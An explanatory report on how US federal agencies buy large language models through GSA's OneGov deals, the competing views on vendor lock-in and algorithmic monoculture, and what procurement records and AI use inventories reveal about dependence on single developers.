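# Measuring government agencies' dependence on a single AI model vendor

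## How US agencies buy AI models and what dependence on a vendor means

US federal agencies use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to draft and summarise documents, translate, and write computer code. Most agencies buy access to these models from companies such as OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) rather than training their own. An agency may depend on one of these companies because it buys from no other, because it could not easily leave, or because its staff do most of their AI-assisted work with that company's models. Any one of these can be true without the others.

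The purchases are recent. According to GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), a review by Congress's audit office, 11 agencies reported 32 uses of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) in 2023 and 282 in 2024. In August 2025 the three companies began to offer agencies their products for a dollar or less. According to a federal procurement official cited in FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*, agencies had placed more than 120 orders by May 2026, and about 3.4 million people were able to log in, whether or not they did. OpenAI said it had over 1 million users across federal, state and local government.

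### From the developer to an official's screen

Claude is a good example because it reaches officials by several routes. Anthropic, the developer, trains Claude and packages it into products. Claude Enterprise runs on Anthropic's commercial infrastructure. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude for Government*, Claude for Government runs in an isolated environment with a FedRAMP authorization, the security approval that a cloud service generally needs before agencies may put government data in it. That environment is inside the authorized system of Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, according to Anthropic's *Claude for government*.

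An agency can also use Claude without either product. MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount* lists Anthropic's programming interface, which lets an agency's own software send text to the model, and two cloud services, Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, which offer Claude among other models. Google also develops its own model, Gemini, so an agency can buy access to Claude from one of Anthropic's competitors.

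An agency may buy a model from a company that did not develop it. Agencies that took up the one-dollar Claude offer of 2025 placed their orders with Carahsoft, which resells other firms' software to government. Carahsoft's *GSA OneGov Initiative*, a purchase guide for agencies, limits the offer to Carahsoft's own government contract and sets the price per organization.

The chain ends with the agency, which decides who gets access and which data they may enter, and the official who types a question. The official may never see the developer's name. Thousands of State Department staff use its internal chatbot, StateChat, for summarising, drafting and translation. In February 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's tools, after a dispute between the company and the Pentagon over how the military could use them. Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model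 in flagship StateChat* (2026) reports that the department kept the chatbot but replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which moved the model's knowledge cutoff back from June 2025 to May 2024.

The number of suppliers an agency has depends on whether one counts vendors or developers. An agency that uses Claude through Anthropic, Amazon and Google has three vendors but one developer, and all the model output its staff read comes from Claude. Conversely, a single contract with Perplexity, which sells agencies a research tool, can give officials access to models from several developers. The vendor matters most for the price an agency pays, and the developer for the content of a memo.

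### The General Services Administration, its schedule and OneGov

The General Services Administration (GSA) is the federal government's central buyer. It reports overseeing more than $126 billion in products and services through federal contracts. Much of this goes through contract vehicles, which are standing contracts that any agency can order from without negotiating from scratch.

The most important vehicle here is the Multiple Award Schedule. GSA's *Multiple Award Schedule* defines it as a long-term governmentwide contract through which companies sell commercial products and services at "fair and reasonable prices". GSA checks a company's finances, past performance and compliance with regulations, settles prices and terms, and lists what the company sells. In a sponsored explainer, GSA (2026) says that about 80% of the schedule's contractors are small businesses. On 5 August 2025 GSA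 announced that it had added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to the schedule.

A listing allows a vendor to sell to agencies but doesn't require any agency to buy, and GSA can withdraw it. On 27 February 2026, the day of the president's order against Anthropic, GSA announced that it was removing the company from the schedule and from USAi, GSA's platform where agencies can try models from several providers. A federal court paused the order on 26 March, and GSA restored the company. The government can therefore do considerable damage to a vendor even while its agencies rely on that vendor, so any account of dependence has to cover the vendor's exposure to the government as well as the agencies' reliance on the vendor.

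In April 2025, GSA launched OneGov, which uses the schedule to negotiate software prices and terms once for the whole government. GSA's reason was that agencies had been paying different prices for identical products. It wanted to deal directly with software makers instead of resellers, but many of the early offers still went through resellers. GSA's portal for buyers, *OneGov IT*, describes this as an intentional transition. An unnamed reseller executive quoted in FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders* thought the fuss was overdone and called OneGov "like any other line item" on the schedule.

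GSA's portal also addresses lock-in, where an agency stays with a vendor it would otherwise drop because leaving would cost too much. GSA says agencies are not locked in, because they choose their own products and must still follow the ordering rules of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook, which include obtaining quotes. That is a fair answer for the day an agency places its order, but it doesn't address what happens two years later, when staff have built their routines around one product and the agency has to decide whether to renew.

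Mike Horton, who was acting chief AI officer at the Department of Transportation until November 2025, told FedScoop that a contract has to fit the needs of the individual agency, and that an agency loses control over a contractor if GSA's contracting officers act as intermediaries. GSA and OpenAI both reply that agencies deal directly with the companies once the terms are in place. Some agencies have used the OneGov deals as a starting point for their own contracts outside GSA, so a list of OneGov orders leaves out some of what the government buys.

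### Paying by seat and paying by token

Software companies have usually charged per seat, a fixed fee for each person with an account. AI companies increasingly charge per token, a short piece of text that is often a word or part of one. The vendor bills for both the tokens the model reads and the tokens it writes.

OpenAI's agreement with GSA for the period from October 2026 replaces per-user fees with charges for usage. MeriTalk's *GSA Expands OneGov Offerings With OpenAI's ChatGPT* reports OpenAI's statement that eligible governments would no longer pay its standard fee of $15 per user per month and would pay half the usual price for usage. Under the standard fee, an agency with 2,000 accounts would owe $30,000 a month in licences even if nobody logged in. Under the new terms, it owes nothing until someone uses the service. GSA adds that there is no minimum order or spending commitment,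 so on paper an agency can leave at any time.

The bill is harder to predict, though. In FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, the analyst firm Gartner objects that vendors do not make clear how they count and bill tokens. Forrester, another analyst firm, says that a few heavy users can account for a disproportionate share of the cost.

Some offers use neither method. In late November 2026, GSA's *Buy SI* page listed token discounts for Claude and ChatGPT, and a price of $0.47 per agency for Gemini. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI.

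What spending reveals about an agency's use of a model depends on how the vendor charges. An agency with ten Gemini users and an agency with ten thousand both pay 47 cents, so the payment doesn't indicate use. Seat fees show how many people have accounts. Token charges track use by volume of text, so they can be much higher for a programmer who has a model work through a large body of code than for a lawyer who asks for one paragraph of a rule, even when the lawyer's paragraph matters more.

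### Three meanings of dependence

Concentration is the degree to which an agency's orders or spending go to a few suppliers. Economists' standard measure of it is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and contract records supply at least some of the data.

Switching cost is the money, time and lost work involved in changing vendors. Much of it lies outside the model. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes a source close to Palantir as saying that swapping one model for another is simple. The magazine's own reporting adds that the hard part comes afterwards, when everything people had built around the old model has to be rewired.

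Share of use is the fraction of officials' AI-assisted work that they do with one developer's models. It is the hardest of the three to observe from outside because contracts contain little information about how much officials use each developer's models.

An invented agency shows how far apart these can lie. It has 5,000 staff and pays for one AI product, a coding assistant for its 100 engineers. Another 2,000 employees use Microsoft's Copilot, which the agency gets at no charge for the first year under Microsoft's OneGov offer. All of the agency's AI spending goes to the company behind the coding assistant, so its concentration is as high as it can be. Yet that company serves only 100 of the 2,100 people who use AI there, just under 5%. And the engineers could probably leave without much trouble. When the Treasury dropped Anthropic, roughly 100 of its engineers had been coding with the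 company's products, and a spokesman told FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* that they had moved "easily" to tools from OpenAI and Google. (A department that has just carried out a presidential order has some reason to say so.)

Real agencies seem to differ in the same way. The State Department's chatbot had thousands of users, which suggests that the model it ran on accounted for a large share of use, but the department still replaced that model within about two weeks. NASA's use of Claude was small, with a pilot chatbot at one centre and another planned at a second, but FedScoop could not establish that either chatbot had another model available.

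### Who does AI policy work

AI policy work here means research, drafting, review and decisions by officials on rules, purchases or enforcement that concern AI. A few parts of the US government do this work.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, tells agencies how they may use and buy AI. In April 2025 it issued two memoranda, M-25-21 on use and M-25-22 on purchasing, which replaced the previous administration's. The Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the president and also works on governmentwide AI policy. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Department of Commerce, writes technical guidance, including a 2024 catalogue of the risks of generative AI. Regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission apply competition and consumer law to AI companies as they do to other companies. Congressional staff draft bills and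 prepare hearings.

Many of these people can use these products. The 2025 Claude offer covered all three branches of government (GSA, 2025). The Senate has approved Gemini, ChatGPT and Copilot for its use, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Claude models are no longer available*. The International Trade Administration, a Commerce Department bureau, was among the bodies that told FedScoop they had stopped using Anthropic's technology or planned to.

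GSA also belongs on the list, because it writes rules for the companies it buys from. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected to parts of a contract clause GSA was drafting, including its "unbiased AI principles". GSA also has a chatbot, GSA Chat, and said after the March injunction that it would offer Anthropic's models there. An official working on a clause that binds AI companies could therefore ask one of those companies' models to improve the wording, and contract records could not show whether anyone did.

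Part of the worry about depending on a single AI vendor predates AI. An agency that cannot do without a supplier may go easy on it, and agencies have relied on Microsoft's office software for decades while other parts of the government investigated the company. That kind of leverage works through prices and the threat of disruption, whether the product is an AI model or a spreadsheet.

Unlike a spreadsheet, an AI model can shape the argument of a memo. Suppose an official asks a model to summarise two thousand public comments on a draft rule for AI developers. The summary determines which objections the official reads and how they are worded, and the company that trained the model may have filed one of the comments. An accidental bias from training would affect the memo just as a deliberate one would, and it would also affect every other office that put a similar question to the same model.

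The relevant measure for this worry is a vendor's share of use among officials who work on AI policy, and governmentwide totals are a poor guide to that share. If a policy office of 500 people moved all its work to one developer's model, the change would involve about 0.015% of the 3.4 million people with access.

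## Three views of agencies' reliance on AI vendors

People who follow the government's AI purchases disagree about which kind of dependence to worry about. Several procurement specialists think agencies are already losing the ability to leave their vendors. GSA officials think agencies have plenty of choice and that buying together gives them more bargaining power. The third view draws mostly on researchers who don't study procurement. They worry about what happens when many people rely on the same model, and an agency's spending is a poor measure of those effects.

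### Lock-in is already forming

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, published a paper on the OneGov prices in March 2026. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) quotes her argument that a nominal price makes adoption sound exciting and low-risk, but the real costs come later. By then the agency's work depends on the product and the agency has less room to negotiate.

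Tillipman accepts that the deals may not tie anyone to a single product in the traditional sense, but she argues that people stay with what they have because switching is such a nuisance. She included herself at a webinar in August 2026, saying she would "weep" if someone told her to destroy the Claude account that holds her projects.

These habits start to cost the agency money at renewal. An agency that has not yet adopted a product can turn down a bad price and lose nothing. A year later, turning it down means interrupting the work of everyone who uses the product, and the vendor can raise its price by almost the cost of that interruption before leaving becomes the cheaper option. Tillipman therefore warns that "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal", and advises agencies to settle the later terms, and prepare to walk away, while the promotion is still running. She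 also notes that the government's purchasing rulebook warns about suppliers that price below cost to win business. Cancelling a product may not end the habit either. FedScoop cites a Thomson Reuters study in which 27% of government professionals reported using AI tools that their organization had not approved.

Michael Garland, a procurement lawyer whose clients include both IT companies and the federal government, thinks the technical side is worse than Tillipman suggests. In a 2026 commentary for Federal News Network, he distinguishes between owning data and being able to use it. An agency can easily move its documents and chat histories to another vendor, but it can't move a fine-tuned model (one that has had further training for the agency's purposes) or an agent that staff have configured to carry out tasks with one company's tools. Nor can it move embeddings, the numerical versions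 of documents that let an agency search its files by meaning. Garland compares these to car parts that fit only one chassis.

Garland calls the resulting problem "cognitive incumbency". A product accumulates something like know-how as an agency uses it, and the agency loses that know-how when it replaces the product. Suppose a contracting office spends a year setting up an assistant with its templates, exceptions and approval steps, and a competitor then offers a better model at a lower price. The office has to choose between a better model with none of that setup and a worse one with all of it, and it may reasonably keep the worse one. Garland also predicts "emotional incumbency", in which staff grow attached to chatbots that vendors have tuned to please them, and a renewal decision starts to feel like a divorce. He has no data for this prediction.

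Garland cites Microsoft as a precedent. In April 2025 the Department of Veterans Affairs signed a $4.65 billion contract for Microsoft software, or $930 million a year, and he thinks a one-dollar AI deal could turn into something similar after 30 years of incumbency. Email avoided this dependence because a common standard existed by 1982, before any vendor was large enough to prevent it, so a Gmail user can still write to an Outlook user. No such standard exists for moving an AI deployment between vendors, and according to Garland nobody has defined what one would have to do. GSA's draft contract clause covers data ownership, which he thinks is useful but doesn't address this problem.

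Garland also expects AI to get expensive. The consulting firm Bain estimated in September 2025 that the industry will need $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030 to pay for the computing capacity it is building. He reckons that if the government paid a proportional share, the roughly $20 billion it spends on commercial software each year would double.

Neither of these arguments requires anyone to have planned the outcome. Nicolas Chaillan, a former chief software officer of the Air Force and Space Force, thinks the deals were "100% designed to get people locked in". Garland finds support for the charge in what the vendors left out. The 2025 offers covered the chat interface but generally not the programming interface, which an agency would need in order to build software that sends each request to whichever vendor it prefers. (The October 2026 Claude agreement does list it.)

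Chaillan's company, Ask Sage, took the charge to GAO, which hears protests against federal contracts. Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement* (2025) lists the grounds, including lock-in, missing security approvals, and breaches of competition and commercial pricing rules. Chaillan accepted that the government may negotiate volume discounts, but he told Washington Technology in *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025) that he didn't know how these discounts had got past GSA's legal reviews.

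GAO dismissed the protests in December 2025 without ruling on their claims, including the charge of lock-in. Washington Technology's *GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts* (2025) reports that GAO treated Ask Sage as a subcontractor, which generally has no standing to protest, because its products were on the same Carahsoft contract as OpenAI's and Anthropic's. The man who made the lock-in charge runs a company that sells to the same agencies.

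*Promoting Competition in Federal AI Procurement* raised this worry before OneGov, while the Biden administration's guidance on AI was still a draft. In it, Eyre argued that the market gives procurement officers "deceptively limited options". Many contractors sell AI services, but Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the cloud computing those services run on, and the leading AI developers have close ties to them. Eyre proposes, among other things, requiring agencies to use several cloud providers and banning the fees that providers charge customers to move their data out.

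### Agencies can still choose

GSA officials also talk about leverage, but they blame its loss on the separate deals that OneGov was meant to replace. Laura Stanton, acting commissioner of GSA's Federal Acquisition Service, said at the same August webinar as Tillipman that fragmented purchasing produced duplicate products and inconsistent terms, and that the government lost leverage because it never negotiated with its full buying power. GSA's *End of Year OneGov Update* adds that buying "as one" brings standardized licensing and clear accountability as well as discounts of up to 90%.

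Stanton uses "leverage" to mean the bargaining power that comes from the size of an order, while Tillipman uses it to mean the power that comes from the ability to refuse. A buyer negotiating for 100,000 users will probably get a better price than twenty buyers with 5,000 users each, but only while the vendor believes the larger buyer could go elsewhere.

GSA thinks agencies could switch vendors because several rivals are on offer at once. In late November 2026, GSA listed discounts on ChatGPT until December 2028 and on Claude until January 2029, and the 47-cent price for Gemini until February 2027. An agency unhappy with one vendor can order from another at a price GSA has already negotiated, and the usage-based terms set no minimum spend. Supporters of this view can also point to the State Department, which replaced Claude in about two weeks after the president's order.

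Competition among developers gives agencies another reason to keep comparing models. In August 2025, days after GSA opened USAi with models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, FedScoop quoted GSA's Zach Whitman as saying, "Every week you have a new model that is potentially outperforming another." If the lead changes that often, an agency does badly by committing to one vendor. It needs a cheap way to tell when to switch, and GSA built USAi for that kind of testing.

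GSA defends the low prices as trials. In an ordinary software purchase, an agency commits to a long acquisition before most of its staff have used the product. In GSA's announcement of the new ChatGPT terms, Stanton explained the 2025 deals by saying that agencies wanted to try the technology first. Some agency officials agree. At an August 2026 forum covered by FedScoop, Geoffrey Sage of NASA's procurement office said OneGov had been "tremendous" for proving value. Anil Chaudhry, the Transportation Department's senior AI advisor, told the same audience that civil servants should take "an educated risk that we can walk back" instead of forcing AI into a five-year planning method. Tillipman doubts that agencies can walk it back.

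A trial also produces records of use. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, said in December 2025 that he didn't expect renewals at a dollar. He expected vendors to show agencies how much they had used and what it had cost to provide, information he thought the government had missed out on in many other purchases. Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's Office of IT Products, likewise said that prices would "eventually increase". GSA thus accepts that agencies will pay more, but holds that a year's experience of a product helps an agency decide whether the higher price is worth paying.

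GSA estimates that the AI agreements saved about $1.4 billion, out of roughly $1.68 billion for OneGov as a whole. The real savings depend on what agencies would have bought at normal prices. Either way, many officials got to try these tools for almost nothing.

### Many offices, one model

Edwards (2025) wrote in *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks To Public Procurement* that the one-dollar deals were more about power than price. She feared that the government would come to rely on a few companies, so that a breach at OpenAI or Anthropic could expose sensitive data and the government would depend on those same companies to fix it.

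A similar worry applies to judgement. Computer scientists and philosophers call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term is borrowed from farming, where a single disease can destroy the whole harvest if every field has the same crop.

Suppose that three offices review a draft AI rule one after another, and that each relies entirely on a model that misses a certain kind of loophole one time in ten. If the three models err independently, all three offices miss the loophole once in a thousand drafts. If the offices share a model that makes the same mistake each time, all three miss it once in ten. No single office has become worse at its job, but the second and third reviews no longer add anything. (Real cases would lie between these extremes, because officials do some of their own reading and a model's answers vary with the question.)

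Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can lower the average quality of everyone's decisions, even when it is more accurate than the methods it replaces and nothing unusual happens. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. They choose in random order, and each hires the available candidate it ranks highest. A firm can get its ranking from a human evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or from the only vendor of an algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking.

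A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Three candidates are worth 10, 2 and 0 to whichever firm hires them. A human evaluator ranks them correctly 80% of the time and in reverse order the rest of the time. The algorithm ranks them correctly 88% of the time and also reverses the order when it is wrong. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

| | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
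|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its own evaluator | 5.48 | 5.21 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 6.01 | 5.40 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. They then average 5.40 each, down from 5.48. When the shared list is wrong, the first firm hires the worst candidate and the second hires the middling one, so nobody hires the best. With separate evaluators, the second firm often has a correct list when the first doesn't, and hires the candidate the first firm missed.

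Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that has this effect, provided the rankings meet two conditions. Roughly, when two equally good rankings disagree about the top candidate, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second choice, and a firm that chooses after its rival must do better when the rival's ranking is less accurate. The loss disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough. In the example, an algorithm that is right 90% of the time would leave both firms slightly ahead, at 5.50.

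This model's lesson for agencies is that a second opinion is valuable when its errors differ from those of the first. Two contracts for the same developer's model don't provide that. The model leaves out governments and prices, and because it assumes a single vendor, it can't be used to determine how many suppliers an agency should have. It also involves competition to hire the same person, which doesn't occur between offices reviewing a rule.

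Raghavan's later work is less critical of monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) examine the common objections, again mostly in hiring. They reject the best-known one, that a shared algorithm shuts more people out of work, because if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whether employers share an algorithm or use different ones. They also argue that monoculture may make discrimination easier to detect and correct, since every outcome comes from one algorithm.

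Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that monoculture loses information. A varied set of algorithms draws on more information than a single one, which favours variety as long as the single algorithm is only about as good as each of the others. But someone could combine the set into one "ensemble" algorithm, which would perform at least as well as the separate ones and often better. Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether this is feasible in practice. The nearest equivalent for an agency would be a platform that puts each question to several developers' models and combines their answers. If that worked, an agency could have a single vendor and still avoid monoculture.

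Economists use the term *price of anarchy* for how much worse outcomes are when everyone acts in their own interest, compared with the best possible outcome. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on that loss in a different model of a hiring market. It concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that model, and leaves other models of monoculture for future work. So theorists disagree about how much monoculture matters, and none of these results was about reading policy.

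*When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what officials do. The researchers gave commercial models the same scoring guide and had them rate how far AI policies dealt with each of five subjects: national security, safety and security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and economic resilience. They first used 91 policies, then tested the results on 883 further documents about AI governance.

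Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, put more than 70% of its weight on a single subject per bill, and more than 80% over a third of the time. ChatGPT and Claude were more than twice as likely as Grok to identify several goals in a policy. One test document was the Biden administration's rule on which countries could get the most powerful American AI systems. When asked simply what the rule was about, all three models described it as a national security document. With the detailed checklist, ChatGPT and Claude also identified its cybersecurity safeguards, compliance requirements and audit mechanisms, while Grok still treated it mainly as an export control.

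An official who relied on Grok's summary of that rule might never learn that it contained audit requirements. Carvão and colleagues can't tell whether the differences come from training, product design, hidden instructions or ordinary variation between runs, but they expect that all of these contribute. The differences could shrink or grow with the next update.

They want agencies to test how models behave before buying and to record which model and version they used, how they prompted it and how they checked the result. They don't recommend buying from several suppliers. Based on their findings, adding a second supplier would help only if its model identified different things. An agency that moved from ChatGPT to Claude might see less change than one that moved from either to Grok.

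### Five questions on which the views differ

These views make different predictions, and the evidence bears on them at five points.

1. What do purchase records and AI inventories show? If most agencies buy from several developers, that supports GSA's claim that they have a choice. On the third view such records settle little, because an agency can pay three developers and do nearly all of its work with one.

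2. Do low prices bind? Tillipman expects agencies to stay with the product they tried, on worse terms, because their staff have got used to it. GSA expects them to use what they learned in the trial and drop whatever wasn't worth the money.

3. Does security authorization narrow the choice? A discount on a rival product is of little use to an agency that isn't allowed to put its data into it. Chaillan complained that the 2025 products had not been through FedRAMP. If agencies hold vendors to that requirement and few can meet it, GSA's list of offers overstates the competition.

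4. How hard is it to leave? Garland predicts that an agency will lose most of what it has built around a model. The departures from Claude in 2026 are the best test so far, although many of those agencies had used it for only a short time.

5. Does share of use become influence? Officials might consult one model all day and still check its summaries against the documents and reach their own conclusions. If they don't, the third view's concern applies even to an agency that pays 47 cents and could change vendor tomorrow.

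## What procurement records and AI inventories reveal

The federal government publishes its contract awards, notices of many planned purchases and a yearly list of civilian agencies' AI uses. These records show agencies buying and trying AI from many companies, which supports GSA's claim that agencies have a choice. But the records contain very little about how much officials use each product, and they often don't name the developer of the underlying model.

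### Contract awards and notices

USAspending.gov is the US government's public spending database. For each contract award, it lists the agency, the company that signed the contract, the money committed and a short description of the purchase. It has no consistent label for AI, as Precision Federal, a website on federal AI contracting, points out. So an analyst has to search the descriptions for terms such as "artificial intelligence", and will miss an order described only as "ChatGPT licences".

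The company that signs a contract is often not the model's developer. If one agency ordered Claude and another ordered ChatGPT, both through the reseller Carahsoft, both would appear in the records as Carahsoft customers. A reader could tell the orders apart only if the agencies' descriptions identified the product.

Integrators, contractors that combine several firms' technology into one system, have the same effect. If an agency hires Booz Allen Hamilton to build an assistant that runs on Claude, the award goes to Booz Allen. If the agency gets Claude through Amazon's Bedrock instead, the cost is part of a cloud bill that also covers storage and computing. GSA wants direct deals with software makers, which would put more developers' names into the records, but its buying page still refers agencies that want Grok to a reseller.

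One-dollar orders barely register in this data. When the OneGov deals began, agencies generally had to report individual purchases only above $10,000, so many of these orders may not be in the database. Even a hundred recorded orders would add only $100 to total spending. An analyst who ranked AI products by spending for late 2025 would therefore put the OneGov versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini at the bottom, even though agencies were making them available to their staff at the time.

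GSA's totals fill part of this gap, but its count of more than 120 AI orders doesn't show how they are divided among products. There could be forty orders for each of three products, or a hundred for one of them. The count also leaves out deals that agencies negotiated for themselves. Washington Technology's *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B as agencies weigh future of AI* (2026) reports, for example, that the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which runs the main public health insurance programmes, has obtained technology discounts beyond OneGov.

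For larger purchases, an agency that wants to buy from one supplier without competition generally has to publish its reason on SAM.gov, the government's site for contract opportunities. If the reason is that staff already rely on the product, the notice is direct evidence of dependence. But agencies normally request quotes for schedule orders through GSA's ordering system, not SAM.gov, so most OneGov orders would not appear there.

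Some AI reaches agencies in ways that are even harder to trace. In April 2026, GAO reported that some agencies had used agreements not governed by federal acquisition regulations, and that companies had sometimes introduced AI capabilities when the agency had no specific AI requirement. If a company adds an assistant to software that an agency already licenses, there may be no new award on record.

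### Brookings' study of AI contracts

*Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), a study for the Brookings Institution, found 1,743 new contracts between September 2023 and March 2026 with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their descriptions. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion of the contracts' $91.8 billion potential value. A supplier's share of potential value is therefore mostly a share of money that agencies haven't committed and may never spend.

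The Department of Defense had 1,319 of the contracts and 98.9% of the potential value. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) came next with 134 contracts, followed by NASA with 71. Civilian agencies together accounted for about $1.1 billion, so any governmentwide ranking of suppliers by value mainly reflects defence contracts.

Of the suppliers, 87% held only one or two contracts, while a small number held a significant amount of the contract value. *Federal AI Spending in 2026* (Dawson, Denford and Desouza, 2026) lists Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC as the firms that dominate that value. None of the five develops ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, but all of them can build systems on other companies' models. Anthropic's government service runs inside Palantir's environment, so some apparent dependence on Palantir may also be dependence on Anthropic.

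Denford and colleagues take the many small vendors as a sign of a healthy market. That may be true of the firms that build AI applications, but it doesn't follow that the market for models is healthy too. If twenty small contractors each build a tool on the same developer's model, procurement records will list twenty suppliers, but the agencies would lose all twenty tools if the developer withdrew.

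The study also found that agencies had awarded a significant number of contracts without competition, probably because they believed only one firm had the capability they needed. This is some evidence of dependence, but the unique capability could be a contractor's knowledge of a weapons system, and the contractor might easily be able to replace the AI model it uses.

The study's growth figures need careful reading. It reports 489 contracts in its whole 2024 sample but 657 for the Defense Department alone that year. The samples also cover different lengths of time, about 20 months for the 2024 study and 30 for the latest one, so the twentyfold rise in potential value is about thirteenfold per month.

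### How agencies report their AI uses

The AI use case inventories come closer to showing what officials do with AI. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to list AI uses whether they built the system or bought it. The list includes uses in preparation, pilots, systems in operation and those retired since the previous inventory. OMB's form has a field for the vendor's name, "if applicable", but none for the model's developer.

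The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies don't have to file an AI inventory. Other agencies leave out national security systems and most basic and applied research, and they may withhold an entry from the public where the law allows it. The requirement doesn't cover Congress, whose staff also use these products. An analyst therefore can't use the inventories to fill the gaps in Brookings' contract data, because nearly all of the contract value in that data is from the Department of Defense, which doesn't file one.

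OMB also lets agencies report 20 common uses collectively, because it considers separate entries for everyday commercial software impractical. These uses include writing first drafts of documents and briefings, improving the quality of writing, summarising long reports and searching for agency information. They are most of the things a policy official would ask a chatbot to do, so the inventories contain the least detail about the uses that matter most for a model's influence on policy.

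The US International Trade Commission, an independent agency that investigates imports and advises on trade, names Microsoft 365 Copilot in nine of the eleven entries in its *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026). These uses include first drafts and summaries of lengthy reports. For every entry, the commission estimates the number of licences or users as "1-100". That could mean one analyst or a large part of the staff who write the commission's reports, and the same people may be counted in more than one entry.

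The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which decides workplace safety disputes, filled in the same form, and its *Consolidated AI Use Cases* (2025) also has "1-100" beside Microsoft's office software. Larger agencies often list these common uses separately from their main inventory. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* offers a separate spreadsheet with estimated licence counts, and GSA has a separate file for its commercial products. Someone who downloads only the main inventories can miss much of these agencies' everyday use of AI for drafting and summarising.

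### Why the published totals differ

OMB's combined inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 AI uses. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* reports this as a 105% increase over 2024, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* puts the increase at nearly 70%. The percentages differ because the articles use different baselines, and each is correct for its own.

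FedScoop counted 1,757 uses from 37 agencies in the list of AI uses that the CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* dates to 16 December 2024. The 2024 total later grew to 2,133 uses from 41 agencies, according to PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies*. Late filings probably explain the difference. The Department of Justice, for example, updated its file of 241 entries on 21 January 2025, five weeks after the December list.

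The later total is the better starting point because it is more complete, but even the 70% increase from it overstates how much agencies' use of AI changed. NASA's count rose from 18 uses to 425 after it started including research and development uses that it hadn't previously reported. Its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's actual use of AI had not changed much. Without NASA, the increase is about 51%.

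| Comparison | Uses in 2024 | Uses in 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the December 2024 list | 1,757 | 3,611 | 105.5% |
| From the later 2024 total | 2,133 | 3,611 | 69.3% |
| From the later total, without NASA | 2,115 | 3,186 | 50.6% |

The number of agencies also varies. Government Executive reports 56 submitting agencies in 2025. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 41, as does AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent register built from OMB's data file. The difference may be because some agencies, like the trade commission, reported only common commercial uses and so have no individual entries in the combined file.

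Many of the 3,611 uses were not in operation. AI Analytics counts 1,040 as fully deployed, 440 as pilots, 1,479 as in preparation and 314 as retired. The remaining 338 fall into none of these categories. A supplier's share of all entries would therefore give a retired system the same weight as one that staff use every day.

### What the entries reveal about suppliers

Government Executive found 102 uses that ran on a version of Microsoft's Copilot and 25 that used Claude, most of them at the State Department and HHS. It concluded that Microsoft's products dominated the list. Copilot's 102 entries are just under 3% of the total, but the inventory also includes satellites, licence-plate readers and medical software that don't compete with chatbots, so that percentage isn't very informative.

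The four-to-one ratio of Copilot entries to Claude entries doesn't measure relative use either, because each entry describes a purpose and can cover five people or several thousand. Brookings notes that some agencies listed the same tool several times for different offices. The trade commission's nine Copilot lines probably add nothing to the 102, since the commission had no individual uses to report. Agencies had to publish their inventories by late January 2026, a month before the president ordered them to stop using Anthropic's tools, so some Claude entries describe systems that agencies later replaced.

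Copilot is also a vendor's product rather than a developer's model. Microsoft built it largely on OpenAI's models and later added Anthropic's as an option. Most of the 102 entries probably involve OpenAI's models, but an analyst can't confirm that from the product's name.

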